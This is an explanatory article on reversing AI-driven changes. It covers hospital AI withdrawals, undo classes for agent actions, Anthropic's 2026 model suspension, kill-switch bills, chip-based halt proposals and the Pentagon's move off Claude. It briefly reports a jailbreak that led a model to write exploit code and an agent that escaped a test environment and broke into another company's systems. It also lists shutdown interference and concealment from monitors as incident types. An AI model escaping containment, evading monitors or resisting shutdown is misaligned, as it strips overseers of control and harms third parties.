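# What Can Be Undone After AI Changes a Society: Physical, Economic, Institutional and Epistemic Reversal

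## What does it mean to undo a change brought by AI?

Reversibility, in the study of technology, is the degree to which people can stop using a technology and undo what its use has changed. Ecologists, economists and lawyers developed the idea mainly for species extinction, climate change and nuclear power. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because hospitals, firms and governments give AI systems work that people used to do. Some of the resulting changes are easy to undo, as when a user who dislikes a chatbot closes the account. Others are harder to undo because they involve staff who left years ago or computer files that thousands of strangers have copied. A reversal is any deliberate undoing of such a change, and it can have several quite different outcomes.

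### Stopping, restoring, replacing, compensating

In January 2021 the radiology department of Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, began a one-year trial of StrokeViewer, a commercial AI tool that marks blocked large arteries in the brain scans of people with a suspected stroke. Radiologists and residents still read the scans themselves. They received an email when the software had finished with a scan, and could then view its finding in a web browser. *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* (van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 491 scans from that year, which contained 81 blockages of the kind the tool was meant to find. The tool missed 20 and put another five in the wrong place, a failure rate of 31%, compared with published estimates of 6% to 20% for radiologists. In December, users rated how much they would miss the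 tool at an average of 3.8 out of 10. The Dutch health system also did not reimburse its price, and the department stopped using it to look for blockages.

The earlier practice had never lapsed, so stopping the software was enough to return to it. Such withdrawals are not rare. *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands* reports that 23 Dutch radiology departments were using AI products in 2022, and that six departments had discontinued a total of seven products.

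Suppose instead that Radboud had let its night-shift readers go because it relied on the software. Switching the software off would then have left the hospital with neither software nor readers at night. Stopping a system is different from restoration, which means bringing back the earlier state or something its users accept as equivalent. Restoration here would have taken months of hiring.

A change brought by AI can also end with other systems taking the AI's place. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) is an inside study of a large public hospital in Southeast Asia that launched an AI chatbot for its staff in December 2023. Doctors and nurses used it mainly to find out who was on duty. In mid-2024 the hospital moved its rosters to a new app that could not connect to the chatbot, and many of the chatbot's active users switched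 to the app. Meanwhile, some departments had begun to share documents through a new folder system. By the time management shut the chatbot down on 28 February 2025, other systems were already doing part of its work, so the hospital was left with a new arrangement rather than the one it had before the chatbot.

Compensation makes up for a loss but leaves in place the change that caused it. A hospital might keep its scan-reading software and pay the radiologists whose night work it eliminated. The payment may be fair, but it doesn't bring back the night shifts. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, use a borrowed example to distinguish compensation from substitution. A loaf of bread may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water, but it can't substitute for the water because it doesn't quench thirst.

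*Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) also distinguishes stopping a technology from undoing its effects. It defines a technology as reversible if people can both stop its further development and deployment in society and undo its undesirable outcomes, whether material, institutional or symbolic. This requires less than full restoration, since a society that meets both conditions may keep the technology's benefits.

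### Four kinds of obstacle

Physical reversal means stopping an AI system from running by cutting off access, computation or power. How far anyone can do this depends on who holds the system's model. A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, and users reach it over a network, so the provider can cut them all off at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Copies on other people's machines keep working even if the developer later regrets the release.

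Economic reversal means removing AI from production and services at a cost that those involved can bear. The hospital with the chatbot saved money by removing it, because it had been paying for licences, secure hosting and support staff. When a firm has rebuilt its work around an AI system, removing the system can cost more than keeping it. The change then outlasts the reasons for it, which economists call hysteresis. Figures on these costs are scarce, even for hospitals. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed twelve deployments of AI in hospital administration and documentation. It found direct evidence of a permanent exit only for this same chatbot, and nobody had measured what that exit cost.

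Institutional reversal returns functions, authority and working procedures from AI to human organisations, which can be difficult even when money is not an obstacle. Somebody has to decide who signs off what, and who answers for mistakes during the handover. Packer, Dean and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology* that guidance on AI in hospitals covers buying, testing and monitoring, but includes little on how to withdraw a tool when funding, contracts or strategy change abruptly. They surveyed staff at several sites of the NHS, Britain's public health service, after the removal of an AI tool for chest X-rays. Wang and Wang report that the survey documented a logistical burden. Its response rate was 21.4%, however, so it may well over-represent people whom the removal annoyed. Wang and Wang's own checklist for a planned exit covers data and interfaces, retraining,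 contracts, communication with staff, and responsibility for safety, though they note that no evidence yet establishes that every withdrawal involves all of these.

Epistemic reversal can mean withdrawing knowledge that has spread, such as a published method or model weights that strangers have downloaded. It can also mean recovering knowledge and skills that people have lost, such as the ability to read a medical scan without AI. A remedy for one problem does not help with the other.

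Undoing a single change can require all of these reversals. Suppose a hospital wants to stop using an AI system that has been the first to read its stroke scans for ten years. Its technicians can shut the program down in an afternoon, though if the weights are public, this does not affect anyone else's copy. The hospital then has to find money for doctors to read scans at night, competing with every other hospital doing the same. It has to rewrite a stroke protocol that assumes the software will answer within minutes, and give a named doctor the authority that the protocol gave the software. Residents who trained with the system have to learn to read scans unaided, from teachers who may themselves be out of practice. Only the shutdown is quick, and its success is little evidence that the other steps will succeed.

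### When is a change irreversible?

The most useful definitions come from ecological economics. In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) defines reversibility as the capacity to maintain a system's function and restore it after a disruption. It ranges from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. A change's place on this scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what it destroyed. Pols and Romijn use these variables to define irreversibility. On their reading of the literature, a change generally counts as irreversible if it lasts a long time, is impossible or extremely costly to revoke, and destroys or impairs something that has no substitute.

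They then add a party. A change is irreversible for a party X, in their definition, if all of the following hold:

- X can expect the effects to last for X's lifetime or longer.
- X lacks the capacities and resources to undo them and cannot acquire them.
- The effects include the loss of something that X has reason to consider non-substitutable, or the creation of something that X has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

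A change can be reversible for one party and irreversible for another, and a party can be one person or all of humanity. Tanzania's government gave foreign investors 99-year land leases. Pols and Romijn observe that such a lease need not be irreversible for the country, but it is for the smallholder who farmed the land. Similarly, a hospital board can end a contract for AI software, but a radiologist who works there cannot do so alone. Collective control is the ability of people acting together to change how AI is used and to make that change last. It consists partly of making changes that are irreversible for each person reversible for a group.

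Pols and Romijn also object that a definition based on function, such as Verbruggen's, can overlook things that people value for themselves. A rebuilt Eiffel Tower would serve every purpose of the old one, but it would not be the same tower. The objection is somewhat unfair to Verbruggen, whose account of substitutability allows for the importance people give to a thing's strict identity. But it identifies a real disagreement about AI. If scan reading matters only because somebody or something has to find the blockage in time, a better program is a good substitute for a lost human skill, but people who value the skill itself will still count the change as a loss.

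Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that because time runs one way, every loss is irreversible in a sense, even a working afternoon spent on tennis. The word is useful only if it means something narrower, and Sunstein identifies two such meanings. The first is lost flexibility. An investor may buy land containing gold that is unprofitable to mine today, to keep the option of mining it if extraction gets cheaper. Governments facing an uncertain harm can likewise pay now to keep the option of acting later, when they know more. The second is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species. Even if the thing is not infinitely valuable, its loss differs in kind from a loss of money, and treating the two as interchangeable misdescribes it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable when nothing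 can restore the earlier state, or when whatever people can do is not enough.

These meanings lead to different advice. If the concern is lost flexibility, it makes sense to pay extra to keep options open. For example, a hospital might keep some radiologists in practice at reading scans without AI, in case the software disappoints. They are part of its fallback capacity, meaning the people, tools and procedures that can keep a service running without the AI. How much the hospital should spend on this capacity depends on how likely it is to need it. If the concern is irreparable loss, there is no similar way to work out how much to spend. Sunstein says that this conception recommends no particular policy, only a certain way of thinking about the problem.

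Caution can also cause irreversible losses. In Sunstein's example, delaying an oil project in Alaska for five years permanently deprives people of the oil they would have had in those years. Delaying stroke software that works can also do permanent harm. Van Leeuwen and colleagues mention another hospital where the tool, run afterwards on existing scans, found blockages that clinicians had missed. A patient with a missed blockage cannot wait while the hospital keeps its options open. The case for keeping a change reversible is therefore strongest where doing so requires little sacrifice and the uncertainty is large, as in Nijmegen, where the staff were reading the scans anyway.

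### A small-scale test: undoing what an AI agent did

AI agents are systems that use software tools to do things such as edit files, change databases and send messages. Their actions are small enough that researchers can try to undo one and check the result. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) sorts these actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them, and suggests a rule for each class on how freely an agent may act. Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools that agents can call, using AI to help draft the labels.

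| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Tools with this draft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The actor writes back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
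| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate the effect | Never act alone | 115 |

Despite its name, R2 is closer to restoration than to compensating for a loss, since the user accepts the end state as equivalent. Each action is labeled with the highest class that applies to any of its effects. Sending a message to outsiders is therefore R4 even if the sender can delete it afterwards, because the people who read it still know its contents.

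Exact restoration, the R1 case, is possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the actor can already restore that state without help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change may meet only the first of these requirements.

Restoring a saved copy can destroy later work. Suppose an agent saves a copy of a two-paragraph text file, then wrongly rewrites the first paragraph. A colleague, unaware of the error, improves the second. When somebody notices the error and restores the saved copy, the file returns exactly to its original state, but the colleague's improvement is lost. This happened in all four versions of the file that Waghmare and Sufi tried. They also tested two more careful procedures. The first was a guard that restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. It left the file alone, which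 preserved both the colleague's work and the agent's error. The second was a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to separate the agent's edit from the later one. It removed the error and kept the improvement, but when both edits were on the same line, it also left the file unchanged.

Databases behaved in the same way. Deleting a table that an agent had created returned the database to its starting state but also destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime. Whether other undo procedures worked depended on circumstances that can't be inferred from the action's name. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari, and none of the three restored text from a richer editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims and used artificial files on local machines, so the results show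 that such failures occur but not how often.

The file example applies fairly well to larger changes, because people build on whatever state they find. If a hospital reinstated its old stroke protocol word for word after five years with AI, it would also lose every improvement staff had made in those years, including those unrelated to the software. The third requirement applies less well. Outsiders have always seen a change in a society and acted on it, so by that standard almost nothing at this scale can be restored exactly. People can instead hope for an accepted equivalent, which raises the question of who has to accept it.

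People may not even agree on the label. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, withheld judgment on two, and agreed with the draft class for 75 of the other 148, or 50.7%. This rate doesn't measure the scheme's accuracy, because the draft labels were themselves judgments and there were no known correct labels to check them against. The reviewer was also a co-author, and for 139 of the tools Sufi approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. The sample wasn't representative either, because it included every tool with an R1 or R2 label. The pattern of disagreement is more informative than the rate. Sufi's rating was higher than the draft in 67 cases and lower in six, and although 31 tools in the sample had the draft label "restorable", the review gave that class to only two. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who might have observed the change, who can carry out the recovery,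 and whether a possible failure counts.

Scholars of environmental change often leave the same assumptions unstated. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) found that 74.7% of the articles they analysed did not explicitly define either term, although whether a change is reversible can depend on the timespan and area considered. Anyone who claims that a change brought by AI can be reversed should therefore specify for whom, by when, at what cost and back to what. At the end of 2021, the radiology department in Nijmegen could have dropped its AI scan reader, saved money and relied on a practice that had never stopped. A hospital that has since dismissed the staff who read scans at night could still end its contract with the supplier, but that would not restore the earlier service for a patient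 who arrives with a stroke at three in the morning.

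## Can AI systems be switched off?

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off its two newest hosted models for every customer within hours of a government order. A worldwide halt would be different because someone would first have to find the computers, then persuade or force their owners to stop them.

### From the account to the power supply

When a user sends a request to a hosted model, the provider's software checks the user's account, then passes the request through an interface to a running copy of the model, a program that holds the weights in the memory of specialised chips. The chips, which need electricity and cooling, then compute the answer, a step called inference. People can interrupt this process at any stage, but different people control each one, and what survives depends on which stage they stop.

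The most limited way to stop an AI system is to block a single request. Anthropic runs its strongest models alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag requests or answers that look dangerous, such as those that could help in a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the user then gets a notice and an older model answers instead. The user's account stays open, and the stronger model keeps answering everyone's other requests.

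Closing an account stops more. Some weeks before the June order, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company from Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its skill at breaking into software. A source close to Anthropic said that it did so quickly (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Customers can also block models themselves. On Anthropic's plans for organisations, an owner decides which models members can use. On its Enterprise plans, the company's newest model, Fable 5.2, stays off until an administrator enables it. Seven days after launch, however, Anthropic adds it to every role that already has a Fable model unless an administrator has opted out. Some companies have begun asking AI suppliers for something like a kill switch in their contracts, TechTarget reports, which raises the question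 of who controls AI that comes embedded in other software. Closing an account still leaves the model running for everybody else, and the customer can often buy something similar elsewhere.

To stop serving all customers, the provider closes its own interface and usually needs the help of cloud companies and resellers, which offer the same models through theirs. These companies can also suspend a model on their own. The reseller LLM Gateway once suspended Fable 5 over a usage-policy matter with Anthropic. According to its notice, *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, requests for the model then returned an error, and the software that chooses a model for each request skipped it. Even after every interface is closed, copies of the model may keep running for the provider's own staff.

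Engineers at a model's provider or its cloud host can end the running copies of the model. This frees the chips for other work, but the weights remain in storage, and the same engineers can load them again. The owner of a data centre, which is often not the provider, can turn off the computers. This would also stop every other program on those machines, and the provider could restart the model at another site that has a copy of the weights. A utility can cut power to the data centre, which affects even more people who have nothing to do with the model. Large data centres usually have backup batteries and generators, so the utility may have to wait for these to run out or send someone inside to turn them off.

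None of these stops destroys the model, so all of them are easy to reverse. They also do not undo what the model has already done, such as sending messages to outsiders while running as an agent.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a set of prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan.

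The order came the next day at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The department relied on export controls, under which giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States.

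Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American citizens in the United States, rather than risk breaking the order. Its other models kept running.

Several companies cut off access to the models that evening. IsDown, a website that collects notices from online services, has a copy of Anthropic's notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), with a time stamp equivalent to 8:50 pm Eastern if the site uses universal time. About half an hour later, the cloud company Amazon Web Services posted that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, but kept the other Claude models. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, according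 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

When Fable 5 became unavailable, new sessions in Anthropic's products opened with the user's default model or with Opus 4.8, an older one, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces. People chatting with Fable 5 could therefore continue with a somewhat weaker model. Software that called Fable 5 by name through the programming interface received an error, and any program without a built-in alternative would fail until somebody changed it.

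An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm that Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, without giving further details. Herrera and Nolan also report a 90-minute deadline, which they place before the export controls, and their account of the warning relies on a source familiar with Anthropic. Neither article cites a government source for the deadline, and Anthropic's public statements do not mention it. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. This supports the claim that officials pressed for a shutdown before the letter, but casts some doubt on the claim that the company had no warning.

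The ninety-minute deadline is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and it doesn't show how fast Anthropic stopped the models, since both were still online at 2:30 pm, ninety minutes after 1 pm. Anthropic posted its notice about three and a half hours after the written order, and users had lost access a little over four and a half hours after it, so the shutdown took somewhere between those two times. Some of that time may have gone to lawyers and phone calls, so the engineering alone could take much less.

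The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by the count in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day and to customers of the big cloud companies later. Bove writes that this effectively reset things to where they had stood before the government intervened. But although the weights had been in storage all along, Anthropic did not restore exactly the service it had withdrawn. It had added a classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports complaints from some users that the returned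 model was more restricted in coding and censored basic questions in biology.

The episode is strong evidence that physical reversal is possible. One company stopped its most capable models worldwide in an evening, across several resellers, on an order it publicly disagreed with. But the episode is weak evidence about how hard it is to withdraw a model that people depend on. Fable 5 had been public for about three days, too short a time for a hospital or bank to reorganise its work around the model or dismiss anyone because of it. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure measures how many could use it, not how many needed it. Its users could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. The Pentagon's removal of Claude from its own work, which began earlier that year, is a better test of dependence. Withdrawing a model that firms had built on for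 years, together with every comparable model, would be a harder test still.

The shutdown also did not remove the ability that had alarmed the government. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who had seen Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. Officials were worried about more than these tasks, and one told Axios that other models did not match Mythos. Whichever side was right about Fable 5, stopping one provider's model removes an ability only if no other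 model has it.

### What governments could order

The June order used export law, which Congress did not write with hosted AI in mind. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security a power meant for the purpose. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would oblige the companies it covers to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

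- stop inference,
- end users' access,
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk,
- shut the system down.

These correspond fairly closely to the stages of a hosted model, except that the bill doesn't cover electricity or data centres. When it writes the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model's answers, reducing its computing power, disabling a single capability, or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The sponsors thus anticipate that a shutdown can do harm, though the bill doesn't require customers who rely on a model to have a backup.

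After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take any of the four actions. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", with no limit in hours, and confirm that it had done so. The department would then check through audits, technical records or inspections. The company would also have to preserve the weights, which keeps evidence for investigators and means that an order under this bill could not require destroying a model. An appeal would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

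The definitions matter more than the fines. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition excludes new models. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so the rules would not have covered it in its first months unless the department treated a company's successive models as a single technology. The department could close that gap when it updates its definitions, which it would have to do every year. The list of incidents is also narrow. It includes interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system's pursuit of goals that its developer or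 operator did not intend. These count only if they happen outside structured testing, so Amazon's jailbreak, which researchers found while testing the model, would probably not have counted.

The bill might not have covered the incident that immediately preceded it either. In July an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the OpenAI models was unreleased, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the incident happened during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking skills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the incident alongside the bill's two limits, on testing and on systems offered to third parties. One could argue that an attack on another company's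 live systems is no longer part of a test. A law about escaped AI should settle this point, but the bill's text does not.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted a vote before the session ended. Without a vote, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

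The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new obligations in these areas. Trahan said in a November summary that stricter state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast notes that no bill text had followed. Transparency, audit and reporting rules could help officials learn that they need to stop a model, but would not by themselves ensure that they can. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) also points to a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. A pause would require a way to detect training runs, which an off switch for existing services does not provide.

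The European Union already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that govern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate a model and then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American bill, the Act does not require an incident to have happened before the Commission can take these measures.

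It applies only to the European market. To withdraw a hosted model, a provider would have to refuse European customers. It could do this more precisely than Anthropic could exclude foreign nationals, because network addresses and billing details give a fair idea of where a customer is, though some users would disguise their location. The model itself could keep running in Virginia or Singapore and serving the rest of the world.

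### Stopping AI in every country

To halt an activity everywhere, governments would need something that all developers depend on and that inspectors can count. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue that this is computing power, especially the advanced chips that do most AI work. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. Their paper lists what a coordinated halt would require and rates each technique's readiness as "high" if no technological hurdle remains, "medium" if putting it into practice would take significant effort, and "low" if it has no working prototype or important parts are still undefined.

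| Task | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Suppliers' shipment records; inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres | Gathering chips into a few registered data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
| Limit their use | Limits on the computation used in training; controls at the data centre, including switches that disable chips | Deciding which data centres to monitor; chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls built into chips; monitoring by software; limits on consumer computers |
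| Stop the supply | Spotting new chip factories; confirming that a factory has shut down | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting working factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Slow the spread of models | Access for selected users only; limits on open release | Security for weights and secret methods | Models that run only on particular hardware; models that resist further training |

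The paper's ratings are preliminary estimates from July 2025, and they cover only the technology. Inspectors know how to count chips in a building, but the ratings don't cover whether China would admit American inspectors or the United States would admit Chinese ones.

In outline, governments would collect records of past and new sales from chip makers and distributors to establish where the chips went. Owners of large stocks would register their sites, and inspectors would compare the chips they found there with the records. In the strictest version, the owners would then switch the chips off. In a milder one, they would keep the chips running for approved work, and monitors would check that nobody was training a model beyond an agreed limit. Other inspectors would watch the factories, because the number of chips to control would keep growing if production continued.

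Inspectors need to look for different things depending on how far AI has advanced. Barnett and colleagues distinguish the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict inference (running a model) and post-training (adjusting it further after its main training). If no dangerous model exists yet, stopping large training runs may be enough. If one does exist, governments have to control who runs it. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one and leaves inspectors much less to detect.

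Two of the plans that Barnett and colleagues compare are their own. One, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that leaders act only after substantial harm, first containing an emergency and then building a worldwide system for monitoring chips. The other would stop the production of new AI chips. Rival states can verify this with satellite images and electricity records, without seeing what anyone is computing. Barnett and colleagues suggest that it could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips or on research into better methods. That seems optimistic. They cite a forecast that the world's stock of computing power for AI would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate it would have grown about fivefold between their paper and December 2026, and a moratorium would leave all of those chips in use. Better methods would let their owners do more with them every year.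 Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the plan's success depends on how soon governments adopt it.

They also examine three earlier proposals. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades, with licences for training above set amounts of computation. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) relies more on controls in the hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from destabilising projects by threatening to sabotage them. This requires knowledge of the rival's data centres but not the rival's consent. All five plans need substantial control over chips, and most rely on techniques that are far from ready for use.

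The case for controlling AI through chips rests on how few places can make the most advanced ones. Barnett and colleagues put the number of highly advanced chip factories in the dozens, and these need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites or from the company that supplies their electricity. An advanced AI chip, together with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws very roughly one to two kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs 100 to 200 megawatts, about as much as a small city.

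Smuggling weakens this control but does not eliminate it. Shipment records show who first received a chip, but not where it is after it has been resold and taken across a border. Inspectors who compare these records with the chips installed in data centers can discover that a thousand are missing without learning where they are. Chips that report their own location would help, but this is among the techniques with low readiness. How much the missing chips matter depends on the purpose of the halt. A few thousand chips scattered among many buyers would be of limited use for training a model that rivals the largest, but they would be plenty for running existing models.

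Hidden sites pose a similar problem. A hundred chips need perhaps 100 to 200 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply without looking unusual from above. A state could hide far more chips inside a military base or a factory that already uses a lot of power. Barnett and colleagues propose finding such sites through espionage and protected channels for whistleblowers, and they rate both methods as ready. These methods work better against large projects than small groups, because large projects employ many people who might talk.

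Controls on chips work least well for small models. These run on laptops and gaming computers, which are far too numerous to register, and once strangers have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot switch the model off. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer machines out of a monitoring system, unless advanced models have already spread widely or better methods have made dangerous work possible on little hardware. That exception becomes more likely to apply each year as efficiency improves. Controlling chips is therefore a promising way to stop the next very large training run, provided that the countries that make and host them cooperate, but a poor way to stop people everywhere from using models they already have.

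Where an AI system is running matters most in an emergency, such as when it is copying itself from one computer to another or criminals are using it in a large attack. Responders would have to find the machines it runs on, for example by tracing network addresses. They could try to slow its spread by having cloud companies, online banks and freelance-work platforms verify that their customers are human. Shutting it down is fairly simple if it has stayed in a few data centres, but Barnett and colleagues are unsure that anyone could stop it once it has reached large numbers of personal computers. They list shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyber weapons as methods for further research. A blackout would stop the AI only on machines without their own power supply, and it would also cut off every other service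 that depends on the grid, including those that had never used AI.

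## What does it take to remove AI from work that depends on it?

When an organisation switches off an AI system, the work still has to be done. An insurer that uses an AI model to read incoming claims could replace it with another company's model, go back to its old web forms and sorting rules, or hire people to read the claims. Each option is usually harder than the one before. Rival models are on sale today, but the old software may have lost its supplier, and new claims handlers need months of training. In Nijmegen, though, going back to people was easy because the radiologists had never stopped reading scans. Most reports of an organisation "removing AI" describe only the first option, a change of supplier.

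### Changing the supplier: the Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to run on classified US government networks. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that attack without human intervention. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. This label usually goes to foreign adversaries and effectively bars defence contractors from doing business with the company (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

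The department gave itself six months, until the end of August, to remove Claude. It had a replacement within hours, when OpenAI announced a deal to supply ChatGPT for classified military use, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But in mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition from the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

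The move was slow partly because engineers had to detach Claude from each system separately, and any new model had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified data. Scientific American noted that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Operators who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong had to learn this again for the new model, because each model fails in its own way. Air Force Times reported that one supplier, with national-security work potentially worth more than $1 billion, would have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff put off the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers complained that they would lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

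On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, doesn't specify whether this meant 90% of systems, users or tasks. Michael also said that work on Maven, the Palantir platform the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence, had moved "months ago". On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of the BBC report, attributes the missed August target to Claude's presence in many systems and puts the delay at about two months, though it was actually a little over five weeks.

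The Pentagon found a new supplier in hours and needed about seven months to finish moving to it. That is fairly quick for an organisation that struggles to install basic software, but it is evidence only about changing suppliers when rivals are ready. The department still used AI for the work, and may even have come to depend on it more. In the same week as Michael's statement, an official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring in work they had not run through AI at least once. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Using several models should make the next change of supplier easier, but it does not prepare the department to work without AI.

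The change may also outlast the legal decision behind it. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, 17 former national-security officials urged the full court to rehear the case. A win for Anthropic could remove the label, but it would not put Claude back into any system. The department would have to choose to restore it, then repeat much of the engineering and many of the reviews. Air Force Times reported that some officials and contractors had been debating whether to switch to a rival quickly or to withdraw Claude in a way that allowed a quick return.

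### Would removing Chinese models take years?

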